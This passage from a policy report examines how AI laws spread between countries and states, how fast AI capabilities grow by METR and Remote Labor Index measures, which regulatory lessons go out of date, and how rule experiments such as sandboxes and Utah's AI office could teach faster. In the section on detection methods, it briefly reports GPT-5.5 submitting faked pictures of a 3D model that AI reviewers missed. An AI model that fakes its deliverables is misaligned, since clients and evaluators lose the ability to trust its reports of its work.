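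The proposed AI Act offered no such reward, and Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the EU would add one. The AI Act is therefore likely to spread less widely and more slowly than the GDPR did.

Countries also keep copying after they pass their first law. According to *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025), revisions to existing laws now matter more than the addition of new countries, which has not happened before. IAPP reports that the European Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, so countries that wrote their laws to match it will have to decide whether to follow.

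### What six countries did about AI

| Country | Dates | Approach compared with the EU's |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill introduced June 2022, died January 2025 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems, with most details left to later regulations |
| South Korea | Law passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | One law with extra duties for "high-impact" uses, but small fines |
| Brazil | Bill passed the Senate December 2024 | Banned uses and extra duties for high-risk systems |
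| Japan | Law passed May 2025 | No penalties for private companies |
| Vietnam | Law passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | One law that sorts AI systems by risk |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law as of August 2026 | Existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors |

We can't judge how quickly AI laws spread across the world from this mixed group of countries, but they do show that Siegmann and Anderljung were partly right. South Korea and Vietnam, which both trade heavily with the EU, passed binding laws that resemble the EU's. The United States also roughly fit their prediction. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, while Congress passed nothing similar. But Colorado's bill grew out of a group of lawmakers from many states, and may not have been based on the EU's example.

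They predicted less accurately which parts would spread. They expected other countries to regulate AI sector by sector, so that the EU's detailed requirements would spread further than its approach of covering all sectors with a single law. South Korea came closer to doing the opposite, adopting the idea of a single law but making the requirements much lighter.

Canada's bill came 14 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and two years before the Act became law, so anything it took from the EU came from a draft. The bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI, but the government didn't hurry to bring it back. In June 2025 Canada's new AI minister said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should make sure the economy benefited from AI.

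Brazil shows that lawmakers can admire a foreign law without copying it. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the legislator in charge of an early bill in the lower house called the EU's efforts its main inspiration. Yet the bill created no new AI regulator and left most of the work to existing agencies. The version the Senate later passed was much closer to the EU's law.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) explains that Japan's law relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity. The Japanese government said the law was needed because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many people were worried about it. The British government argued in a 2023 policy paper that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology.

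These are reasonable concerns, but the governments were predicting the effects of strict rules and had no results from the EU to cite. Their decisions look mostly like competition, since Britain, Canada and Japan all presented a lighter approach as a way to get more out of the AI industry. Japan matched the EU on privacy, where it could gain free movement of data, but not on AI, where it could gain much less.

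### South Korea's partial copy

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the best case for a de jure Brussels effect. Legislators passed it less than five months after the EU's law came into force, and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the example of the EU and Colorado. The Act gives companies extra duties if their AI makes or strongly influences important decisions about people. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives lending, insurance, hiring and medicine as examples. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes many of the same areas.

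Korean legislators left out the EU's list of banned uses and most of its penalties. The largest fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). The largest under the EU's law is €35 million, about 2,000 times as much.

The Korean government also looked beyond Europe. Its safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in the American frontier laws and ten times the EU's threshold. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Korean law as a mixture of a European model that protects rights and an American one that promotes industry, with more weight on industry. The ministry in charge emphasises "minimum regulation", according to the US International Trade Administration, and Korean lawmakers say that 80–90% of the law is about promoting industry.

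Min writes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that many foreign observers expected the South Korean government's detailed rules to echo the EU's approach. As the title suggests, Min considers the resulting rules stricter in appearance than in effect.

South Korea might well have passed an AI law without the EU. A member of its parliament introduced the first AI bill in 2020, a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and it stalled partly because critics thought it favoured industry over citizens, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. The country also had urgent domestic problems with deepfakes. A US identity protection company found that 53% of the people in deepfake pornography were Korean, and fake images of a leading candidate spread during the 2025 presidential election, after the law had passed.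 The EU probably influenced the form of South Korea's law more than the decision to have one.

### Why the EU postponed its rules

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the AI Act's timetable (Council of the EU, *Draft REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

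| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for new systems | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marks, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
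| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent | None | December 2026 |

The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, said in a statement carried by EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* that the change was meant to make Europe more competitive, the law clearer and enforcement more consistent. The change is part of a wider effort to simplify EU law, which began after two reports in 2024 on the EU's economic weaknesses. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also running late.

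Legislators in both Colorado and the EU changed the duties before anyone had to obey them, but only the EU kept most of them. The EU's bans that began in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that began in August 2025 remain in force. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models.

The delay makes an already slow learning process slower. The duties on uses such as hiring will now start 40 months after the Act came into force, about twice the wait for New York City's hiring law. If researchers work as quickly as they did in New York, they could publish in mid-2028 a first count of who complies. Evidence on whether the duties reduce discrimination would take longer.

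The delay also means nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction about companies. A supplier of hiring software can't extend EU safeguards to the rest of the world until it has built them for Europe. The marks on AI-generated content will be an earlier test, because companies now have to add them in the EU. They could easily leave the marks on everywhere, but they could also treat Europe as a special case. WhatsApp did this in 2021, when it applied some of the most criticised parts of its new privacy terms only outside Europe.

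### Did other countries follow the EU's retreat?

South Korea also softened its law, and it began before the EU did. In June 2025 the ministry told the new president's planning team that it might suspend fines for a time (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*). On 12 November it published draft rules that included at least a year without fines, a week before the European Commission proposed its own delay.

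Lee says South Korea's decision was partly a response to delays in the EU. This is possible despite the dates, because by mid-2025 the EU was already late with some of its guidance and European companies were asking for more time. If Korean officials did react to those problems, they learned something about how hard such a law is to introduce. But they also had plenty of domestic reasons for the decision. Companies had complained about the timetable since early 2025, and one legislator wanted to postpone the law until 2029. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they weren't ready to comply.

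The EU's retreat postponed the date by which companies must comply, while South Korea's delayed only the penalties, and companies' duties there began on time in January 2026. All of South Korea's law therefore took effect before much of the EU's did (Ynetnews, *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*, 2026).

South Korea's ministry is postponing most of its fact-finding investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. It will therefore find out much less about whether companies are complying, which makes South Korea a less useful test for other countries than it could be.

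South Korea's government is at least learning what confuses people about its AI Basic Act. By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the duty to disclose and label AI, according to the journalist 조 (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. In November, a lawyer was still complaining that it was unclear which companies had which duties, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Other governments could now use this information to write clearer rules, though it took 21 months from the law's passage to gather and doesn't show whether the rules protect people.

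Korean legislators have already responded with nine bills to amend the law between late June and early August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would exempt simple photo editing from the labelling duty, but others would strengthen the law by adding controls on dangerous models and on AI agents.

Two of the bills would bring South Korea's law closer to the EU's. One would extend the high-impact duties to AI that assigns work and manages staff, which is already on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The other would require developers to add machine-readable marks and businesses that use their models to add labels people can see, much as the EU's law does. The legislators may have borrowed these ideas from the EU or developed them in response to problems at home. An official in the Korean parliament said that amendments kept coming because practical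 experience had shown what the law lacked.

Vietnam went ahead with its AI law even though the European Commission had proposed delaying some of the EU's AI rules three weeks before Vietnam's National Assembly voted. The law took effect less than three months after it passed, but systems already in use got longer to comply.

A country that copies the EU's rules can also end up with an old version of them. Lee recommends that South Korea introduce penalties in stages and gives as a model the EU's timetable, under which rules for high-risk AI start by August 2027. She published this advice on 7 July 2026, when that timetable was still the law but the EU had already agreed to replace it.

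### Similar labels in four places

Rules on labelling AI-generated content look more like a wave. China, South Korea, India and the EU all started one within a year:

| Place | When officials wrote the rule | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| China | First draft January 2022, detailed rules March 2025 | First rules January 2023, detailed rules September 2025 |
| South Korea | Passed December 2024 | January 2026 |
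| India | Draft October 2025 | February 2026 |
| European Union | Proposed April 2021 | August 2026 |

The EU was the first to propose its rule but the last to bring it into force, so China, South Korea and India may have read the text but couldn't have learned from its effects. South Korea and India could perhaps have learned from China's first rules, which were almost two years old when South Korea passed its law.

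California passed a law in 2018 requiring some automated accounts to identify themselves, before the EU took up the idea. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that if such rules spread, "California effect" would be a better name than "Brussels effect". They wondered whether California had inspired China's first draft, but found no evidence either way.

Governments responding separately to the same problem could explain most of this. By 2025 anyone could make a convincing fake in seconds, and governments everywhere were hearing about fraud, election fakes and sexual images. Companies also have only a few ways to tell people that a picture is artificial. They can put a visible label on it, hide a mark in the file for software to find, or do both, so officials could easily choose the same solution without reading each other's rules.

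The details suggest that the four governments didn't all work from one text. In the EU, companies that provide AI systems must mark their output in machine-readable form, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). China requires both visible and hidden labels. South Korea lets companies choose between a visible label and a machine-readable mark for most content, but expects a clearer notice on realistic fakes. India's draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of an image, a figure that the other three don't use and that the Indian government later dropped.

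The labelling rules share a general idea, but they have no arbitrary detail in common that would suggest copying, like the three-hour reminder in American states' chatbot laws. Copying is most plausible in South Korea, where the labelling duty is part of a law that resembles the EU's in other ways. For China and India, the simpler explanation is that they faced the same problem.

Governments can arrive at similar rules in the same month without needing each other's example, because they are reacting to the same public scandal. In January 2026, the scandal was that users of xAI's Grok chatbot could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual ones. In May, the EU's institutions agreed on amendments that include a ban on such AI systems, and Minnesota banned "nudification" tools.

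### What public AI registers can tell us

Das and Guha tried to detect copying by measuring how similar governments' public registers of their own AI systems were. The data cover 72 countries and 8,368 entries. For each pair of registers, they divided the number of fields that both had by the number that at least one had. If one register has ten fields, another has eight and they share six, then there are 12 different fields between them and the score is 0.5.

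The scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Chile and Colombia had the most similar registers, as we would expect if countries copy others in their region. But the next most similar pair was Mexico's register and a database of public-sector technology in Europe.

If registers spread by copying whatever was popular at the time, those launched close together should be more alike. Pairs launched within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average, and pairs launched further apart scored 0.504. When Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the launch dates among the registers, a gap at least as large appeared in about 18% of the shuffles. Chance could therefore explain the gap, so the dates provide no real evidence of copying.

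They don't rule out diffusion, either. A country that copies a well-known register five years after its launch makes two distant registers more alike, which narrows the gap the test measures. If the test had found a clear cluster, Das and Guha would have called it consistent with diffusion, without claiming to know whether the governments had learned, competed or followed fashion.

Unusual features would be better evidence of borrowing than overall similarity. Only the US register had a field explaining how to appeal against a system's decision. If another country's register adds one with the same wording, the source of the idea will be much easier to identify.

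## How quickly does AI change, and which lessons does that make out of date?

By one widely used measure, the length of software task that the best AI models can complete doubles about every four months. The quickest apparent example of one state learning from another's AI law is Vermont, which took just under 18 months to learn from California's defeat in court. So a lesson that depends on what a particular model can do may be out of date before anyone acts on it. Lessons about how companies, officials and judges behave should last longer, because their behavior changes much more slowly than the models do.

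### What the measures count

The four-month figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour ones and hardly any that take a day has a horizon of about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended, and that the tasks are tidier than most real jobs.

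Time horizons doubled about every seven months in METR's original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the chart has since shown a doubling about every four months. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse when a task called for judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

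Researchers have a better estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

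The Remote Labor Index tests AI on something closer to ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, attempt the same projects. Human reviewers then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *AI打工大排行*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

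That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, though better models probably account for only part of it. In the July round, the testers added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. They also let the leading model spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals. The score can't keep doubling either, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and a second would take it past 100%.

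In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents. The decline slows after a score is first reached, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later, so the 13-fold rate can't be extrapolated indefinitely. Prices can also fall because companies are selling at a loss.

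### Most forecasts made in 2025 were too slow

Experts advising a legislator in 2025 would probably have overestimated how long a finding about AI would hold. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

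Todd also underestimated progress on some tests. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a problem of this kind in September 2026.

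Even people who follow AI full time have had trouble predicting its pace. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software work were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. That gap matters for judging how quickly a law will age, because most AI laws deal with what people do with AI, not its test scores.

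### Will the pace continue?

The main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development, and whether scores on tidy tasks say much about messy work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were helping the company do research faster. Newsroom America reports a possible doubling of the pace of progress. If that cut the doubling time from four months to two, time horizons would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. But outsiders can't check the claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

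Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts already exaggerate the length of tasks AI can handle. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their own staff give to AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the estimated task length was 33 times that found at OpenAI and 41 times that found at Google, and the gap was growing. Progress is still fast, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

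Epoch's researchers had a similar experience when they tried models on their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met, on average, about two-thirds of the standards for each task. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none did the work as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

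Naam is persuasive about ordinary work, but which measure of AI progress a legislator should watch depends on the law. Hospitals and employers need AI that works nearly every time, so findings about how they use it may stay current longer than METR's chart suggests. A criminal attacking a water utility can fail nine times and try again, so for a law on catastrophic risks, the most a model can do matters more than what it does reliably. The measures that show faster progress are the safer guide for such a law.

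### How much changes during a learning loop

If a learning loop, from one government's rule to another's response, takes *L* months and a measure of AI doubles every *d* months, then during the loop:

*growth = 2^(L/d)*

The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow during each loop if the loop started now and the trend held. It uses both the older doubling time of seven months and the recent one of four months.

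| Length of loop | AI law that took, or will take, about this long | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None so far | 3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | California's election deepfake law to Vermont's | 6 times | 23 times |
| 24 months | Illinois's frontier law to its first audits | 11 times | 64 times |
| 48 months | New York City's hiring law to the city's promise of better enforcement | 116 times | 4,096 times |

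Small errors in *d* matter a lot over four years. If the true doubling time were 10% shorter than four months (3.6 months), the last figure would be about 10,300, and if it were 10% longer (4.4 months), about 1,900. The four-year figure is therefore too uncertain to take literally, but even at the slower pace, an evaluator who starts with one generation of AI will finish with a very different one.

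This growth doesn't by itself make a law fail, because most of the facts a law relies on have little to do with how long a programming task AI can finish. Companies in three states must report serious incidents with their models, and they can do that just as well if the models become 64 times as capable by METR's measure. The duty might even become more useful. Better programming ability also doesn't affect whether a lonely teenager heeds a reminder that the chatbot is a machine.

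The growth matters when a rule or a finding relies on AI being unable to do something. Then the formula can be turned round to estimate the usable life of a lesson. If the assumption breaks once AI can do tasks *R* times as long as today's, it lasts for:

*usable life = d × log₂(R)*

Suppose a state finds that employers have people check AI's work on any project longer than a week, because AI can manage only tasks of about five hours. A 40-hour working week is eight times as long, so AI would reach it after three doublings. That would take about 12 months at the recent pace, or 21 at the older one, and the finding would then be out of date. Both periods are shorter than the 25 months New York City's hiring law took to produce its first published findings.

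### Which lessons go out of date

| Subject of the lesson | Example | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Computation thresholds | California's line at 10^26 operations, September 2025 | Developers get the same abilities with less training |
| Named products | Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 | A rival overtakes it |
| Detection methods | AI graders for freelance work, July 2026 | New models make mistakes that the method misses |
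| Reporting | New York City employers' missing audits, late 2023 | Companies stop minding bad publicity |
| Audits | Audits that New York City employers paid for and didn't post, 2023 | The same |
| Enforcement | New York City's complaints helpline, December 2025 | People can easily see when software has harmed them |
| Courts | The ruling against California's election deepfake law, August 2025 | A higher court disagrees |

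A threshold based on training computation is a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. As developers find more efficient methods, a model below the threshold can match older models that were above it. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch's price figures cover running models, not training them, so they don't show how fast this is happening. California's legislators evidently expected the threshold to need updating, since they told the state's technology department to review the law's definitions, with its first advice due 15 months after the governor signed.

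Findings about a single product can go out of date even sooner. Manus led the Remote Labor Index when the index appeared, but within nine months another agent had scored more than six times as high. A careful government study of Manus, begun that October, could easily have come out after most people had lost interest in the product. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing rules that aren't tied to one product. Minnesota's nudification ban applies to any tool that makes fake nudes, so it will still apply after people stop using xAI's Grok.

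Detection methods go out of date because what they have to detect keeps changing. The Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human reviewers with AI reviewers calibrated on older models. The AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could only catch this by opening the 3D model itself. A regulator who had tested the AI reviewers a year earlier might have found them accurate and written them into a rule. METR has had a similar problem with its tests. It released its first set in March 2025 and a larger one in early 2026, and by May it was warning that the larger set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

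The New York City findings concern fairly simple hiring software, which may soon be outdated, but they are mostly about how people behave. Employers had reasons to decide that the law didn't apply to them, or to keep an unflattering audit private. Developers of frontier models will have the same temptations when Illinois's audits start in 2028, though Illinois gives them less discretion by requiring published summaries. The finding that few applicants complain should also last, since software that works entirely in the background will be no easier to notice.

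These longer-lasting lessons can still go partly out of date. Judge Mendez objected that California's election law punished too much speech, which is true however good the fakes are. But when Judge Park struck down Hawaii's law, one alternative she suggested was teaching voters to recognise deepfakes. If fakes become impossible to recognise, that alternative disappears, and another state might defend a similar law more successfully. Similarly, the lesson that audits need a public register will probably outlast the lesson that one audit a year is enough. At the recent pace, METR's measure grows eightfold between annual audits.

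### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the rules for it, which lawyers call the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor who helped popularise the term in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), blamed the many laws that assume technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts that were becoming slower to adjust.

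Colorado and the EU both postponed major AI rules before companies had to follow them. But American states haven't been slow to pass laws on deepfakes and chatbots. They have lacked time to find out whether the earlier laws worked. Passing laws faster doesn't solve that problem, and it may make it worse if more states commit themselves before the first results are in.

David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought that the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. The mistake was understandable, since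 nobody had yet seen a city built around cars.

AI agents are at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma. Most businesses could still easily change how they use agents, but legislatures have little evidence about what to require. In four years they may have good evidence, but thousands of companies may also have reorganised their staff around agents and would lobby to keep those arrangements. Falling prices shorten the early stage because they let more companies adopt agents sooner.

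Legislators can partly avoid this dilemma by writing rules that still make sense when an unforeseen harm arises. The usual advice is therefore to regulate what people do and the harm it causes, and to say as little as possible about the technology. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether the fraudster uses a letter, a telephone or a cloned voice. On this view, the pacing problem arises largely because legislators write rules about the latest product instead of the conduct they object to.

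### Can laws about conduct handle AI agents?

Agents are a good test of this view because many early AI laws assume that a person is talking to the software or reading its output. That assumption is clearly a problem for some of those laws. For example, a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is an AI does nothing for someone whose agent is using the chatbot for them. Within two years of passing their country's AI law, South Korean legislators had proposed adding controls on agents.

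Laws about conduct and harm do better on the whole, but not always:

| Law | What it is written around | Would it cover harm by an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont's election deepfake law (2026) | A person who breaks it "knowingly and intentionally" | Doubtful if nobody asked the agent for a fake |
| Texas's AI law (2025) | Building AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Probably not if the bias was an accident |
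| Connecticut's AI law (2026) | Discrimination by an employer, who can't blame the software | Yes |
| California's frontier law (2025) | Catastrophes, including ones a model causes without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if the harm is large enough |

Suppose a campaign manager tells an AI agent to raise doubts about an opponent's health. Without the manager's knowledge, the agent makes a realistic video of the opponent collapsing and posts it without a label. Vermont's law regulates conduct, as the usual advice recommends, but it may not work here because the manager didn't know about the video and the state can't fine an agent, which isn't a person. Prosecutors might argue that the manager should have expected something like this, but that is a lower standard than the law's "knowingly and intentionally".

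Texas and Connecticut both tried to prevent discrimination, but their laws would treat an AI agent that screens job applicants differently. Such an agent could learn to reject older women without anyone intending it. The Texas law depends on what the builder intended, so it would probably not cover this case. Connecticut holds the employer responsible for the decision whichever tool made it, so it matters little whether the tool is a scoring program from 2023 or an agent that runs the whole search.

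A law can become outdated even if it names no technology. Many older rules about conduct depend on what a person knew or meant, which worked well when a person took every step, but AI agents take some of those steps themselves. The rules most likely to last name no technology and also specify who is responsible for the result. Such rules can punish a small business for something it could not realistically have prevented, so a legislature may reasonably prefer to let some harms go unpunished.

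General wording also makes a law harder to learn from. Colorado's original duty to take "reasonable care" against discrimination might have covered agents without amendment, but companies couldn't be sure what it required, and legislators replaced it before any judge had interpreted it. New York City's law was specific enough that students could check whether employers had posted the required documents. Rules like that can produce findings within months, though the findings may soon be about software that nobody uses. A general rule should last through several generations of AI, but other states may have to wait years for court cases to settle what it means before they know what they would be copying.

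## Can experiments with AI rules be designed to teach faster?

Governments could learn from many AI rules sooner if they decided what to measure before the rules started, but they seldom do. Utah, which has moved fastest, opened an office to study AI in May 2024 and had a law on mental health chatbots by March 2025, partly because of the office's research. But that research covered the chatbots' dangers, not how well any rule reduced them. In regulatory sandboxes, which relax rules for firms testing products, firms have mostly learned how to comply and officials have mostly learned how to write rules. Sandboxes have produced much less evidence about whether a rule protects people.

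### Halving the loop

The invented chatbot disclosure rule took 36 months to get from one legislature to the next, six months longer than its lesson stayed useful. A state that planned for learning might do it in half the time:

| Lag | Months before | Months after | What the state changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage to start | 12 | 3 | The largest companies start first |
| Start to effect | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
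| Effect to measurement | 9 | 3 | Researchers already have a baseline survey and agreed definitions |
| Measurement to adoption elsewhere | 9 | 6 | The report comes out just before other legislatures meet |
| Total | 36 | 18 | |

If the neighbouring state also gave its largest companies three months to prepare, its rule would start in month 21. It would then have nine useful months, instead of none, before people stopped typing to chatbots.

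A staged start also gives researchers a comparison group. Suppose 40% of large companies' customers and 38% of small companies' customers mistake the chatbot for a person before the rule. Six months after the rule takes effect for large companies, the figures are 25% and 33%. The small companies improved by five points without the rule, so researchers would credit the rule with ten points of the large companies' 15-point improvement. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is easier to believe if their figures had moved together beforehand.

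These experiments need data from before the rule. New York City had 19 months between passing its hiring law and enforcing it. If the city had collected impact ratios from a sample of employers in that time, researchers could have compared those ratios with later audits.

Shared definitions matter most for rare harms. If a kind of incident happens once every five years in each state, a single state will typically wait years for its first case. Twenty states using the same form would record about four a year. But the states can't simply add up their counts if one includes near misses and another includes only deaths.

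### Choosing who goes first by lottery

Large and small companies differ in many ways, so choosing at random which companies start first would give a fairer comparison. None of the AI laws described so far began this way, but cities and states could randomise enforcement without changing the law. New York City's consumer department, which says it is short of resources, could pick the employers it inspects by lottery, then check whether those employers comply more than the rest.

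A standard rule of thumb gives the number of employers it would need:

*employers in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

Here *p* is the average compliance rate across the two groups and *d* is the difference the city wants to detect. With this many employers, the city would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. To tell 5% compliance from 15%, it would need 144 employers in each group, or 288 in all, fewer than the 391 that Cornell's students checked in two months.

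The same formula shows why a lottery would not help with the worst harms. Suppose one chatbot user in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and a rule would prevent a fifth of those deaths. A trial lasting a year would need 3.6 million users in each group. It would need even more if the state assigned whole companies to the groups, because one company's users tend to resemble each other. Frontier models have too few developers for a lottery to be much use.

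A lottery also leaves some people unprotected for longer, which is hard to defend if the state could protect everyone at once. A lottery is much easier to defend when there are too few inspectors to visit every employer, since some would go uninspected anyway. Where the harm is serious, a state could protect everyone but test two versions of the rule. For example, it could require some chatbots to remind children every hour that they are talking to an AI, and others every three hours. States have already chosen both intervals without knowing which works better.

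### The British sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, for new financial products. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied for the first two rounds. The regulator accepted 50, and 41 of them tested a product. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020) that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that did not enter.

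Other governments also set up sandboxes, and by November 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial ones in 57 countries. Cornelli and colleagues published their findings that month, so almost none of those governments could have been acting on them. The findings are also about investors, and a sandbox can help a firm raise money, by making it look trustworthy or showing it how to satisfy the regulator, without making its customers better off.

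Firms also choose whether to apply to a sandbox, and the regulator chooses among the applicants. A careless firm is unlikely to volunteer for supervision. Like the Chinese policy experiments in prosperous areas, a sandbox may therefore show how a rule works under unusually good conditions.

### Utah's ten-month law

Utah gave its AI office a more ambitious job. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) directs the office to evaluate the "effectiveness and viability" of current and proposed AI rules. When the office launched its programme that July, TechBuzz News (2024) reported that it planned to use experimental data to determine which policies work before recommending them to legislators.

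The Utah Office of AI Policy chose mental health chatbots as its first subject in its opening month, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* already predicted a draft bill by the end of the year. Staff surveyed licensed professionals and ran panels and focus groups. They told legislators in the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) that about 5% of the state's therapists reported that AI had harmed a client. They proposed protections for users, guidance for therapists, and a safe harbour to shield responsible developers from some legal claims.

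Much of this ended up in H.B. 452, which the legislature passed unanimously, as Utah Policy's *Utah Paves the Way in AI Governance* reports. The law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' personal information. It took effect on 7 May 2025, a year after the office opened.

That is impressively quick, and the learning is useful. But the 5% figure is a share of therapists, and many chatbot users never see a therapist. It shows that some people were being harmed, but not how often or whether disclosure would have helped them. Repeating the survey now that the law is in force would give at least a rough idea of whether things have improved.

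The sandbox cannot have contributed much to the law. Its first agreement, in 2024, was with ElizaChat, a company whose app offers emotional support to school students. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a pilot that evaluates how well the app spots students at risk and passes urgent cases to a human, but it gives no results.

At least one other state has looked at Utah's work. A paper from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board lists Utah's law, its four-person AI office and its 54-page guidance for therapists, as well as the text of a draft bill. It also lists a Nevada law that forbids AI systems from providing mental healthcare. Kansas officials could therefore compare the wording of two opposite approaches, but not their results.

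### Letting AI renew prescriptions

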